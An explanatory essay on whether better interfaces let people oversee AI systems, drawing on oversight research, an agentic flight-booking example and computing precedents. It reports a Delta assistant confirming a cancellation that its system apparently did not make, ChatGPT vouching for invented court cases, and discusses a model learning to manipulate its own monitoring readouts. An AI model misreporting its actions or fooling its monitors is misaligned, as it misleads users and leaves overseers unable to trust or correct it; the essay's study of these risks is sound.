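# User interfaces and AI safety: whether better displays help people understand and supervise AI systems

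## How an interface could affect the safety of an AI system

A user interface is everything through which a person sees and directs an AI system, including the text and pictures on the screen, the buttons, the warnings, and the voice and manner in which the system answers. Interfaces matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, because people can only correct mistakes they can see. Some writers therefore argue that better displays would let people with no technical training supervise AI systems. Others answer that a friendly display may raise people's trust without helping them catch mistakes. Judging between these views requires knowing how an interface could make a system safer.

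The most familiar interface, the chat window, shows the user little besides the system's answers. Some researchers have put a panel of gauges beside the chat to show things the answers leave out, such as the system's estimate of the user's age.

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, needs a different kind of interface. This usually includes a trace, a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons, and buttons to approve a step or stop the work. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a November 2026 article in the travel magazine AFAR, describes using one. The writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare. It then stopped to collect the traveller's details, and again for approval to go ahead.

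### Five steps from display to safety

Suppose a traveller asks such an agent for a flight on Friday 12 March, and it picks one on Thursday 11 March. Nothing crashes and no warning appears. The booking looks finished and correct, which makes this a silent error. For the display to save her from it, five things all have to hold:

1. The display is faithful: its readings match what is happening inside the system or what the system did.
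2. The person notices the part that matters.
3. The person understands it.
4. The person acts on it.
5. The action changes what the system does.

The trace can be unfaithful even when she is careful. It might show the Friday she asked for while the airline's computer holds an order for Thursday. Something similar reportedly happened to a Delta Air Lines passenger in August 2026. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a travel blogger's account, reports that the passenger asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant confirmed this, but Delta's refund record listed both flights, and the airline had given back all 32,400 miles she had spent. This is one passenger's story, and the blogger is guessing that the assistant may have described what she wanted without checking what the ticketing system had done.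 If the guess is right, reading the chat more carefully would not have helped her.

People can miss an error even when the trace of an AI system's steps is accurate. A traveller checking a booking might see forty lines of identical grey type, with the date on line thirty-one. If she skims to the price and the green tick at the bottom, she may not notice that the ticket is for Thursday, the wrong day, and the booking goes through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human supervision of AI, lists poor interface design, too little viewing time, lapses of attention and gaps in training among the reasons people miss such cues.

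The user might also notice "11 Mar" but mistake it for the Friday. Printing the weekday beside the date would fix this, but misunderstandings quickly become more difficult to prevent as the material gets harder. For example, a gauge that reads "72% confident" is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the figure refers to the date, the price or the whole task.

Even a traveller who understands the problem may not correct it. She may assume that the agent had a reason, such as a cheaper fare on Thursday, and after a wait like the one in AFAR's test she may not want to start again. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that an effective supervisor needs: power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. An interface can make the last two easier or harder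 to maintain, but it cannot supply them, because they come from the person and her circumstances.

Finally, she may press the stop button too late. The payment has cleared, the fare is nonrefundable, and the button halts only the agent's next step. Sterz and colleagues call controls that make no real difference "pseudo-options", and give malfunctioning stop buttons as an example. Similarly, human staff reportedly told the Delta passenger that they could not restore the trip and that a new one-way ticket would cost nearly twice as much. Better screens do not always solve this problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even after a redesign, tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations still doubted that their corrections mattered.

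Gaube and colleagues give a similar list of five preconditions: the information is available, people detect it, they interpret it correctly, they are able to intervene, and a workable intervention exists. Their list differs from this one at the start because they don't make the truth of the display a separate condition, though they mention valid confidence estimates as a useful cue. That omission would hardly matter for a boiler's pressure gauge, but it matters for an agent because the system that made the mistake may also have written much of the record.

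Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chances multiply. Write p₁ for the probability that the display shows the error truly, p₂ for the probability that the person then notices it, and so on up to p₅. The chance that the display leads to a correction is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If the chance of success is 90% at every step, P is only about 59%. If the chance of noticing falls to 30% and the other steps stay at 90%, P drops to about 20%, and clearer wording or a better stop button cannot raise it above 30%. If the stop button does nothing, P is zero however good the display is. These figures are made up, and a traveller has other ways of finding out, such as the airline's confirmation email. Still, the formula shows why a large improvement at one step can barely improve safety.

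### Oversight, gates and switches

In the plain sense, oversight means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues define it more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which a person is assigned and trained to monitor the system and intervene where necessary. They judge its success by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A traveller using a booking app oversees it only in the plain sense, because nobody appointed or trained her to do so.

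A person can supervise an AI system from two different positions, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare to a gate and a switch. If the booking agent cannot pay until the traveller clicks "approve", she is a gate. If it pays after sixty seconds unless she clicks "stop", she is a switch, able to halt or redirect a purchase that otherwise goes ahead. The two screens might look almost identical, but if she steps away for a few minutes, the agent will buy the ticket only in the second case.

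Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every action does not by itself amount to oversight. Someone who clicks out of habit is part of the process but checks nothing. A person who is prepared and able to intervene may give better protection, even if the process can run without them. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, like a driver who sets the destination and also supervises the automated driving, but they warn that it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process one is busy running.

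*Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, a November 2026 trade news report in The Paypers, describes a trial in which an AI agent found, booked and paid for a real flight after the customer had approved the booking and the amount. Mastercard's software linked the payment to that approval and would have blocked the payment if the details had differed. This protects against an agent that buys something the customer didn't approve, but it wouldn't help a traveller who had approved a Thursday flight by mistake, because the payment would match her approval.

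According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems with appropriate interface tools for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely, using a stop button or something similar. For the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

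### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A person who accepts an AI system's output when it is wrong over-relies on it. A person who rejects an output that was right under-relies on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these things, treat both as failures, and the ticket example shows why:

| | The ticket is right | The ticket is wrong |
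|---|---|---|
| **The traveller accepts it** | Useful work done | Over-reliance: the error goes through |
| **The traveller rejects it** | Under-reliance: useful work lost | Error caught |

If ten of an agent's hundred tickets are wrong, a traveller who rejects all hundred catches every error. She gets a perfect score if only errors are counted, but she also rejects ninety good tickets and must book every trip herself, so the agent hasn't helped her.

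Counting only the errors people catch can also mislead anyone testing a display. Suppose people caught four of the ten errors and rejected five good tickets with the old screen, and they catch eight errors with a new one. If they reject ten good tickets with the new screen, it has helped them tell right from wrong. If they reject seventy, it has mostly made them suspicious, and a large red warning on every page might have worked as well. Researchers do not always collect the data needed to distinguish these cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, though ten used a related measure of how often people switched to the AI system's right answer after first giving a wrong one.

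Rejecting a correct AI answer and acting on a wrong one are both mistakes, but they need not be weighted equally. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the usual standard of care. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. That argument is sound as long as the fallback is good. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and patients could die as a result.

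One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. Designers also have to consider other causes, since a traveller without this bias would still accept the Thursday ticket if the trace was false or she had only five seconds to decide. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Warning people about their own habits is a weak remedy if the screen encourages those habits.

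A better goal is calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Knowing how accurate the system is overall is not enough for this. If our traveller knows that nine in ten of the agent's tickets are correct and trusts each one accordingly, she still can't tell which one is for the wrong day. Raees and Papangelis similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude and often a broad impression, from reliance, which is what people do case by case. To improve calibration, a display has to show something that differs between a correct ticket and an incorrect one.

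### Four outcomes that studies measure

Studies of interfaces use similar names for different kinds of success. The easiest kind to measure is how much users like the interface. PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026) appeared in July, about a month before the passenger's complaint about her lost return flight. Both reports can be true, because a satisfaction score does not measure how many errors an assistant makes, and customers can be much happier with it overall even if some of them receive a false confirmation.

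Felt understanding is how well people say they understand what the system did. It may be more closely related to safety than liking is, but the traveller who took 11 March for a Friday would sincerely say that she had understood the trace. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected ratings of this kind, such as confidence, trust, usefulness and understanding. They warn that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the system when they should.

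Researchers must know which outputs are wrong to measure detection, so they usually plant errors and count how many of them people find. This gives much stronger evidence, provided the study also counts the good outputs people rejected. It measures whether people notice and understand errors, but not what happens afterwards. If a traveller spots the wrong date but cannot get her money back, the study still counts that as a success.

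Gaube and colleagues include avoided harm in their definition of effective oversight, and it is the hardest outcome to observe. An experiment with pretend plane tickets can record who pressed stop, but nobody in it misses a flight. Researchers would have to follow real bookings to find out whether fewer people arrive at the airport on the wrong day.

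## The argument for widening oversight through better interfaces, and the objections

Better interfaces could help a traveller check her own ticket. Many supporters also hope that large numbers of people without technical training could use them to examine AI systems and find faults that specialists miss. They usually cite the graphical desktop as a precedent, because it opened computers to people who could not or would not learn typed commands. They disagree about what the equivalent for AI would be, and about how much of today's AI it should replace.

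### A model people could walk through

The most radical proposal comes from ank, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *All of ank's Comments + Replies*, ank compares chatbots to the command line and AI agents to scripts, the lists of commands that a computer runs by itself. Graphical systems came after both, and ank thinks AI still lacks an equivalent. The comments also compare a chatbot to a librarian who reads out short quotations but lets nobody into the library, and an agent to a librarian who also goes out and interferes with other people's property. The proposal is to turn the model into a place that people can enter, rather like a video game, where humans are the only agents.

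The proposal describes a language model as a collection of words joined by vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like directions and distances. The model file stays the same when someone uses it, and the computer produces text by calculating a path through it. ank wants a person to choose the path. Suppose words appear as objects in a 3D world, and a player stands beside a monkey. The nearest object is a pair of chewing lips, and stepping over to it makes her text "monkey chews". A banana is close by, an apple is a little farther off, and an old tyre is much farther away because monkeys rarely chew tyres. A writing tool built this way would show hundreds of possible words, several steps ahead, as 3D shapes.

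A player who always steps to the nearest object will write roughly what a chatbot would have written, so she benefits from seeing the alternatives. If the model chooses among 100,000 word fragments at each step, there are 10²⁵ possible paths of just five steps. The landscape would also change as she moved, because a language model works out the likely next word from all the text so far. A banana that is close after "monkey chews" may be far away after "the mechanic's monkey chews". Although the model file stays the same, the computer would have to run the model again at every step to redraw the scene.

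Other forum members were mostly sceptical. Milan W could not see how the game would work, later called the idea "intriguing", then asked how a place could be useful if nothing in it moved. ank answered that it would hold many moments side by side, like the frames of a film, and that visitors would animate it by moving between them. daijin asked why a plain chat window wouldn't do, argued that people already avoid libraries because the texts are dense and the right passage is hard to find, and doubted that "wrapping some fake grass around it" would help.

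Vladimir complained that the posts offered nothing new or plausible in a readable form. Garrett Baker suspected that the ideas were weak, since ank seemed unable to explain any of them in a post of reasonable length. Both complaints are partly about the writing, which ank, who is not a native English speaker, admitted was confusing. Seth Herd's reply is harder to answer. He expects people to build general AI systems that follow instructions unless opinion shifts dramatically, so he works on making them safe. ank concedes that a walkable model might take longer to build than a general AI agent.

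ank's case for safety depends on people giving up agents. A static model cannot act, so it cannot make an agent's mistakes, such as booking a flight for the wrong day. But today's models are also static files until somebody runs them, and anyone with a copy of the file could run it as an agent. ank therefore wants the chips that run AI to block banned models. One commenter pointed out that adding a tiny amount of noise to a banned model's weights would get it past a blacklist, and ank responded by proposing a list of permitted models instead. The proposal's safety now depends mostly on policing hardware and very little on the walkable display.

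It would also have a high economic cost. The traveller from the earlier example would have to go back to booking her own flights, and a forum reader objected that it would discard the large economic benefits of agents along with their risks. ank was willing to allow agents that a person starts and supervises for less than an hour. That is a sensible compromise, but the Gemini agent in AFAR's test needed only 21 minutes to find its fare. An agent could make many silent errors within the limit, and someone would still have to catch them.

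### Gauges beside the conversation

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ask for much less. They think a neural network with 100 billion parameters should have instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. A panel beside the usual chatbot conversation would show the System Model, their term for the network's internal representation of itself, and the User Model, its representation of the person it is talking to.

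Their best example comes from Portuguese, in which speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. In one conversation about clothes for a formal event, ChatGPT addressed the user as a man until she mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched to feminine forms. An English speaker would probably never see that switch. Assumptions about age or location might be just as hard to see, and a 53-year-old in London would want to know if she was getting advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland. A gauge for the System Model might show whether the chatbot was writing fact or fiction.

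Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that plain dials and blinking lights will be enough, and may help by reminding people that they are dealing with a machine. A display can be useful even when the system's internal picture is wrong. On a Tesla's screen, the surrounding cars sometimes appear to jump between lanes while the driver waits at a traffic light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of its surroundings is uncertain. Similarly, a gauge showing a system's guess about the user's age could prompt her to state it if the reading flickered between "adult" and "child".

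The argument assumes that neural networks contain representations of the world that people can interpret. There is some evidence for this. Researchers found, for instance, that a language model trained only on transcripts of Othello games had formed an internal representation of the board. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the general claim is controversial. When they wrote, they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a System Model or User Model in any large system. Researchers have since built working dashboards, so they can now test the idea.

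The 2023 essay is about people watching their own conversations. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a 2024 talk, Viégas makes the broader claim that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can make AI safer only if lay users have access to it as well as experts. That seems too strong, because specialists could repair a model for everyone, just as engineers can recall a car with faulty brakes without teaching its drivers how brakes work. Her case is better for faults that arise in a single conversation. The user may be the only person watching it, and knows personal details, such as their own age, better than any expert does.

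### Tools built around checking

The developers of the Metaformalism Copilot, an open-source tool for working through arguments, have a different complaint, which is that the chat assistant did not come from studying users. It began as a device for safety research, and they say the document that first described it mentions no user studies and cites no work on interface design. They also think a chat window makes software seem more like a person than it is and makes it easy for people to stop thinking about their own work.

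Their tool breaks a text, such as a paper or a rough idea, into a network of linked claims that the user can edit. The AI system drafts a precise version of each claim and then translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof can pass this check without proving what the user intended. For example, Lean might correctly confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 when the user wanted to prove something else entirely. The tool is therefore designed so that people spend their time judging whether the formal claim still matches their original idea, which the computer can't settle.

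The history doesn't prove that chat is a bad interface, since a design can turn out well without user research. But the developers haven't shown that their own design is better. They mention tests by several friends and say they find the tool useful themselves, but they report that the translation into Lean often fails and that the tool doesn't always break arguments down finely enough.

### The argument they share

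None of these writers sets out the whole case for widening oversight, and Viégas and Wattenberg would probably not sign up to all of it. As a chain of premises, it would look something like this:

1. Unfamiliar interfaces keep most people from understanding AI systems.
2. Better interfaces would remove that barrier.
3. If more people understood AI systems, they would find more errors.
4. Once people find errors, someone corrects them.

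If all four are true, better interfaces make AI safer. Each of them is open to doubt.

### Whether the interface is the barrier

The comparison with the command line is weak in one respect, because chatbots, like the desktop, already spare people from learning commands. *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (Schneier on Security, 2024) points out that people used to have to learn the computer's language to get results, and that chatbots let them use their own. Anyone who can write a text message can ask a chatbot for a tax calculation.

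But asking for work is different from checking it. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) separates three things an interface should help with: telling the system what to do, following how it does it, and judging the result. Chat makes the first easy but helps less with the other two. Anyone can read an agent's report that "I've corrected the dates in your spreadsheet", but it gives them nothing to check. Even giving instructions becomes awkward when the details matter. *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, a designer's essay, says ordinary language can get you to the right neighbourhood but is not much help in finding the right house.

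In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, also likened chatting with a model to typing in a terminal. He was interested in how quickly people can check the model's work. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?*, a summary of the talk, gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool that marks the AI system's proposed changes against the old version so that a person can review them quickly. This narrower version of the command-line comparison is more convincing. Chat has made AI usable by almost everyone, but checking its work may still need better tools.

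Another objection is that the barrier may be the subject matter. Suppose an AI system prepares a tax return and applies the wrong treaty to a foreign pension. Even if a clear layout highlights the treaty, the pensioner won't recognize that it is the wrong one unless she knows some tax law or asks someone who does.

The reply is that the way people write a problem down can change how hard it is. A schoolchild can multiply 47 by 36 on paper, but would struggle with XLVII times XXXVI. Perhaps someone will invent a notation that makes neural networks easier to understand, as Arabic numerals made arithmetic easier. That is a fair hope, but nobody has such a notation for a large model yet, and children still need lessons to use Arabic numerals. The first premise is therefore most plausible for errors that people would recognise if they saw them, such as the wrong date on a ticket, and much weaker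 for errors that they wouldn't recognise however long they looked.

### What a display leaves out

A panel can show only what researchers know how to measure. They may be able to read a chatbot's estimate of the user's age from its network, but that doesn't mean they can tell whether its legal advice is wrong. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that a network may combine readable representations with many memorised statistics that nobody can interpret. They answer that a partial display can still be useful, which is true of a car's fuel gauge even though it doesn't show the state of the brakes.

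An incomplete dashboard works in a car because drivers know that the fuel gauge has nothing to do with the brakes. Users of a new AI panel may not know what its dials leave out. If the dials for age, location, and fact or fiction all look normal, a user might reasonably assume that the whole answer is correct, even though none of the dials measures that. The user could then be worse off than with no panel.

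Designers also have to leave out some things they could measure. Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a programming assistant that estimates its user's skill. Users have a reason to see the estimate because it affects the help they get, but some would find it insulting. Viégas and Wattenberg think only extensive experiments can settle which readings are helpful in practice.

The model might also make the readings misleading. Viégas and Wattenberg consider a system that ends up trying to harm people. A readout of its internal state would be a valuable safeguard, because it would give people information about the system that the system itself might not have. But they ask whether the system could learn to manipulate the readout, or trick a user into describing the dials to it. They suggest social norms as one defence, such as a rule against telling a robot its own emotions. This might protect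 against careless users, but it wouldn't help if the model had already learned in training to keep the dials looking normal. To detect that, researchers would need to compare the readings with what the system does.

ank's way round the selection problem is to show people everything. That creates a different problem, because people then have to find the part that matters among 10²⁵ five-step paths. Access on its own may also change less than ank hopes. ank suggested displaying the contents of image-generating models as a 3D gallery, expecting the public to be outraged by what they saw. A sceptical reader replied that LAION, a database of images that developers use to train such models, was already open to anyone and had caused fairly little outrage.

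### How many more errors people would find

Adding reviewers helps only if they can recognise errors. For some tasks, spotting errors is easier than doing the work. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in but only a minute or two to check. The Metaformalism Copilot is meant to make arguments easier to check too, by cutting them into small steps that a person can check in a single sitting. But someone must still judge whether the steps together make up the original argument, and that may take as much expertise as checking the argument whole.

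The effect on numbers of overseers can be worked out. Suppose that each reviewer has a probability p of catching an error and that the reviewers work independently. The chance that at least one of ten catches it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 0.415 for every error, each reviewer misses more than half of them, yet ten reviewers together catch 99.5%. Widening oversight is attractive because it seems to produce nearly perfect review from mediocre reviewers.

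Now suppose that half the errors are hard, with a 0.08 chance of being caught, and half are easy, with a 0.75 chance. Those are the lowest and highest rates on any task in a 2026 study of people supervising AI coding agents, but the even split is made up. The average reviewer still catches 41.5% of errors. The ten together now catch only about 78%, because they repeatedly find nearly all the easy errors but miss 43% of the hard ones.

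| Reviewers and display | Errors caught out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, every error equally easy to catch (0.415) | 995 |
| Ten reviewers, half the errors hard (0.08) and half easy (0.75) | 783 |
| Twenty reviewers, the same mix | 906 |
| Ten reviewers, with a display that raises the hard errors to 0.20 | 946 |
| Any number of reviewers, with a display that leaves the errors out | 0 |

Getting back to 99.5% with the mixed errors would take 56 reviewers. A display that raised the chance of catching a hard error from 8% to 20% would help more than doubling the number of reviewers. This is a good argument for better interfaces, but more because they could make hard errors easier to see than because they could bring in more people. If an interface attracted a million new overseers but left the chance of catching a hard error at 8%, it would be useful only if many of them reviewed the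 same piece of work.

Even the 78% is an overestimate, because real reviewers are not independent. If they all use the same screen, and it puts the date on line thirty-one, they will all tend to miss the date. People with different training or tools would miss different things, so ten varied reviewers might do better than a much larger group of similar ones.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of the ten wrongly objects to 5% of good outputs, about 40% of good outputs will get at least one objection. Somebody then has to sort the real errors from the mistaken complaints, possibly the specialist whose time the crowd was meant to save. The group could require two or three objections before acting, but would then miss more of the hard errors, which usually attract one objection or none.

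### Who can fix what they find

The last premise is fairly safe when a user finds an error in her own conversation, because she can correct it herself without anyone's permission. If the panel beside the chat shows that the system has classified her as a teenager in Cleveland, she can tell it that she is 53 and lives in London, then check whether the panel changes.

When the fault is in the model, however, a member of the public can't fix it herself. If she walked through ank's library and found that the model gave worse medical advice to women, she could complain to the company, which might fix the fault, disagree, or have no way to remove it without damaging something else. Similarly, the Delta passenger had found her error, but the airline's staff told her they couldn't restore the trip.

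ank does have an answer, which is to give the public a vote. On an "AI Election Day", held at least once a year, people would decide how they wanted their AI to be changed. A walkable model might help voters see what they were voting about. But companies would have to accept the result, and somebody would have to turn millions of votes into a change in training that did what the voters intended. Laws and institutions would have to supply that power, and a display cannot.

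## What earlier computing and cockpit design showed

The graphical desktop made computers easier to use, but it is a good precedent for AI only if better displays also helped people understand what a machine was doing and catch its faults. Researchers measured some of these effects separately for a few older technologies, and one often improved without the others.

### The graphical desktop

In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman asked readers to imagine steering a car by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES, then typing another command to find out where the car was. He thought many office programs worked like this. A direct manipulation system instead always shows the object the user is working on, such as a page of text or a picture of a file. The user acts on it by pointing or pressing a labelled button, sees the result at once, and can easily undo the action.

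Shneiderman relied mostly on users' enthusiasm as evidence, though he cited a finding that people took half as long to edit text on a full-screen display as with an editor that showed one line at a time. He was more cautious about whether visual displays help people understand a system. In a series of experiments, people who had a detailed flowchart of a computer program were no better at understanding, debugging or changing it than people who had only the code. He also warned that users may grasp a visual analogy quickly but then draw the wrong conclusions from it about what the system allows.

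In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to explain why such interfaces feel easy to use. They described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge the result. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. If the gauge shows only the current level, she has to take two readings some time apart and subtract, whereas a gauge that shows the rate of change lets her read it directly.

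In these terms, the trouble with chat is that it narrows the gulf of execution much more than the gulf of evaluation.

Hutchins and colleagues compared interfaces that work like a conversation with interfaces that work like a small world, where the user acts on the objects herself. ank's walkable model would be an extreme example of the second kind. But they warned that a direct interface doesn't necessarily make a task easy, because even when the user stops noticing the interface, she still faces all the difficulties of the task. For example, a pensioner could drag the wrong tax treaty onto her return as easily as the right one. They also thought a script was usually better for repetitive work, which counts against ank's plan to do without agents.

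*User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces* (Whiteside, Jones and colleagues, 1985) was an early test of whether graphics made the difference. It measured how 76 people with varying computer experience performed on seven systems, some of which used typed commands, some menus and some icons. The systems differed greatly in usability, but performance and preference were related to how carefully a system was designed, not to its style of interface. People had trouble with feedback, help and navigation in all three styles. The study can't settle the matter, because it covered only two or three systems of each style and icons were still new, but it is evidence against the idea that replacing text with pictures is enough.

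Graphical systems almost certainly attracted people who would never have learned commands. The US Census Bureau found a computer in about 8% of households in 1984, the year Apple launched the Macintosh, and in 51% in 2000, when nearly all home computers had graphical desktops. But computers also became cheaper and more powerful, and the internet gave families a new reason to buy one. Hutchins and colleagues noted that a graphical drawing program had existed since 1963, and thought its ideas took twenty years to spread mainly because of hardware limitations.

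There is much less evidence that the desktop helped people understand computers, and part of its appeal was that they no longer had to. Someone who drags a document into a folder doesn't need to know how the disk stores it, at least until something goes wrong. In *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*, Nielsen describes a common Macintosh error message, "An Application could not be found for this Document". He had often seen it cause severe problems for users, including one who had used a Macintosh for a full year.

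### ChatGPT's launch

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was probably the closest thing to a desktop moment for AI. Developers already had access to similar models. OpenAI had offered them GPT-3 since 2020, and they had been using InstructGPT, which OpenAI described as a sibling of ChatGPT, since January 2022. ChatGPT gave the public a free web page with a box to type in and a model that OpenAI had trained to hold a conversation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it passed a million users within five days.

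The chat window doesn't fully explain the launch's success, because the price and the extra training changed as well. But the launch shows that a company can open an existing technology to a mass public without a major advance in the technology itself, which is good evidence for the part of the desktop analogy that concerns use.

ChatGPT's interface is poor evidence that better displays help people understand AI systems. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. A few months later, a New York lawyer used it for legal research, and his firm filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. He later told the court he hadn't known it could make cases up. He had no trouble using the interface, but nothing in it distinguished invented cases from real ones.

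The chat format may also affect how people see an AI system. Johnson and Roberts wrote *Direct manipulation*, a short piece about the Xerox Star, an early graphical office computer. They suggested that direct manipulation encourages people to see the computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to see it as an assistant. People are less likely to look for faults in an assistant's work if the assistant sounds sure of it.

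### A polished program for secret email

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) studied PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with the kind of graphical interface that reviewers liked. They chose it because it looked well designed by ordinary standards, and they wanted to know whether meeting those standards was enough when a mistake could expose a secret.

PGP gives each person a pair of keys. Anyone can have a copy of the public key, but only the owner has the private one. To send Ann a secret, Bob encrypts it with Ann's public key, and only her private key can decrypt it. PGP's buttons had pictures of padlocks and keys, which are misleading because the same key normally locks and unlocks a door. A user who relies on the pictures may expect to encrypt with her own key.

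Whitten and Tygar asked twelve people to act as volunteers on a political campaign and email the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues. All twelve were experienced email users, most worked in fields other than computing, and none could explain public keys beforehand. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher posing as their colleagues replied to their emails.

Only four participants sent the team a correctly encrypted message. Seven of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt used only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the result. One participant made a new pair of keys for each colleague, which didn't match the keys the colleagues already had. Three people sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message for him.

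The third person is the worrying one because protected and unprotected emails looked the same to him, so he had no reason to try again. Whitten and Tygar therefore asked for more than ease of use. In their definition, people must know which security tasks they need to do, be able to work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and be comfortable enough to keep using the software. They also pointed out that people rarely use a computer for the sake of security, so designers can't assume that users will look for problems. The same is true of a traveller who wants a holiday and has no particular wish to supervise an AI agent.

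Only twelve people took part and four succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The study also had no group that used typed commands, so it can't show that the graphics did harm, and they may well have helped. It does show that an attractive interface can leave a basic misunderstanding in place. People still struggled with later software. BuzzFeed News reported on a follow-up with a newer email tool, in which nine pairs of participants failed to exchange an encrypted message and only one of those nine got as far as exchanging public keys.

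Most people eventually got encryption through software that handled it for them. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all of its more than one billion users, and hardly any of them had to learn what a public key was. The change made them much safer while barely improving their understanding of encryption.

### Chrome's security warning

Google's Chrome browser warns users when it can't confirm that their connection to a website is private. If it isn't, someone between the user and the site, for example on an airport's Wi-Fi, could read or change the data they exchange. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned this warning and tested separately whether people understood it and whether they obeyed it.

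They replaced the old text, which was full of phrases about certificates and issuing entities, with a short warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They then collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. In one, they asked whether people who ignored the warning while checking their email risked having a hacker read it, which is correct, or getting malware on their computer. The share who chose correctly was 37.7% with the old text and 49.2% with the new.

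The old wording had misled people, so they did worse than the 50% that guessing would give. The new wording raised the share of correct answers by more than eleven points, to roughly that level. It made no clear difference to how well people identified which information was at risk. About three-quarters of those who saw a warning for Facebook chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computers.

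Felt and colleagues then tried the warnings on real users of Chrome's test versions. Their new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". To find out whether the words or the layout mattered, they also put the new words in the old layout:

| Words | Layout | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
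| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new words added 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout with the grey background added another 26.2. When Google released this version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62% across tens of millions of warnings. It was still 61% several months later, so the effect was probably not just novelty.

This is the section's best evidence that an interface can change what very many people do. It also clearly shows behaviour improving without much understanding. Felt and colleagues had wanted understanding more than better behaviour, and they called the result disappointing.

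They also could not tell which warnings came from real attacks and which from badly configured websites. People may have become better at avoiding attacks, or they may have turned back more often whatever the cause of the warning. This matters less for a browser, because leaving a web page usually does little harm, than for an AI agent's request for approval. If a designer makes "reject" the big blue button, the traveller with ten wrong tickets in a hundred will avoid more bad flights but also lose good ones, because the layout doesn't help her tell them apart.

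### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Pilots have much more training than browser users, and their displays changed too. In the early 2000s, makers of small aircraft replaced round dials with computer screens, an arrangement known as a glass cockpit. By 2006, more than 90% of new light piston aircraft had one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, expected the screens to make flying safer and tested this in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010).

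It compared single-engine aircraft that had one kind of cockpit with those that had the other, all built between 2002 and 2006. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) gives the number of aircraft. Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, gives the number of accidents for each group and the rates per flight hour, and AVweb's *NTSB: No Evidence Glass Cockpits Improve Safety* gives the number of fatal accidents. The rates per 1,000 aircraft are calculated from these figures.

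| | Glass cockpit | Conventional cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 23 | 50 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 7.1 | 8.1 |
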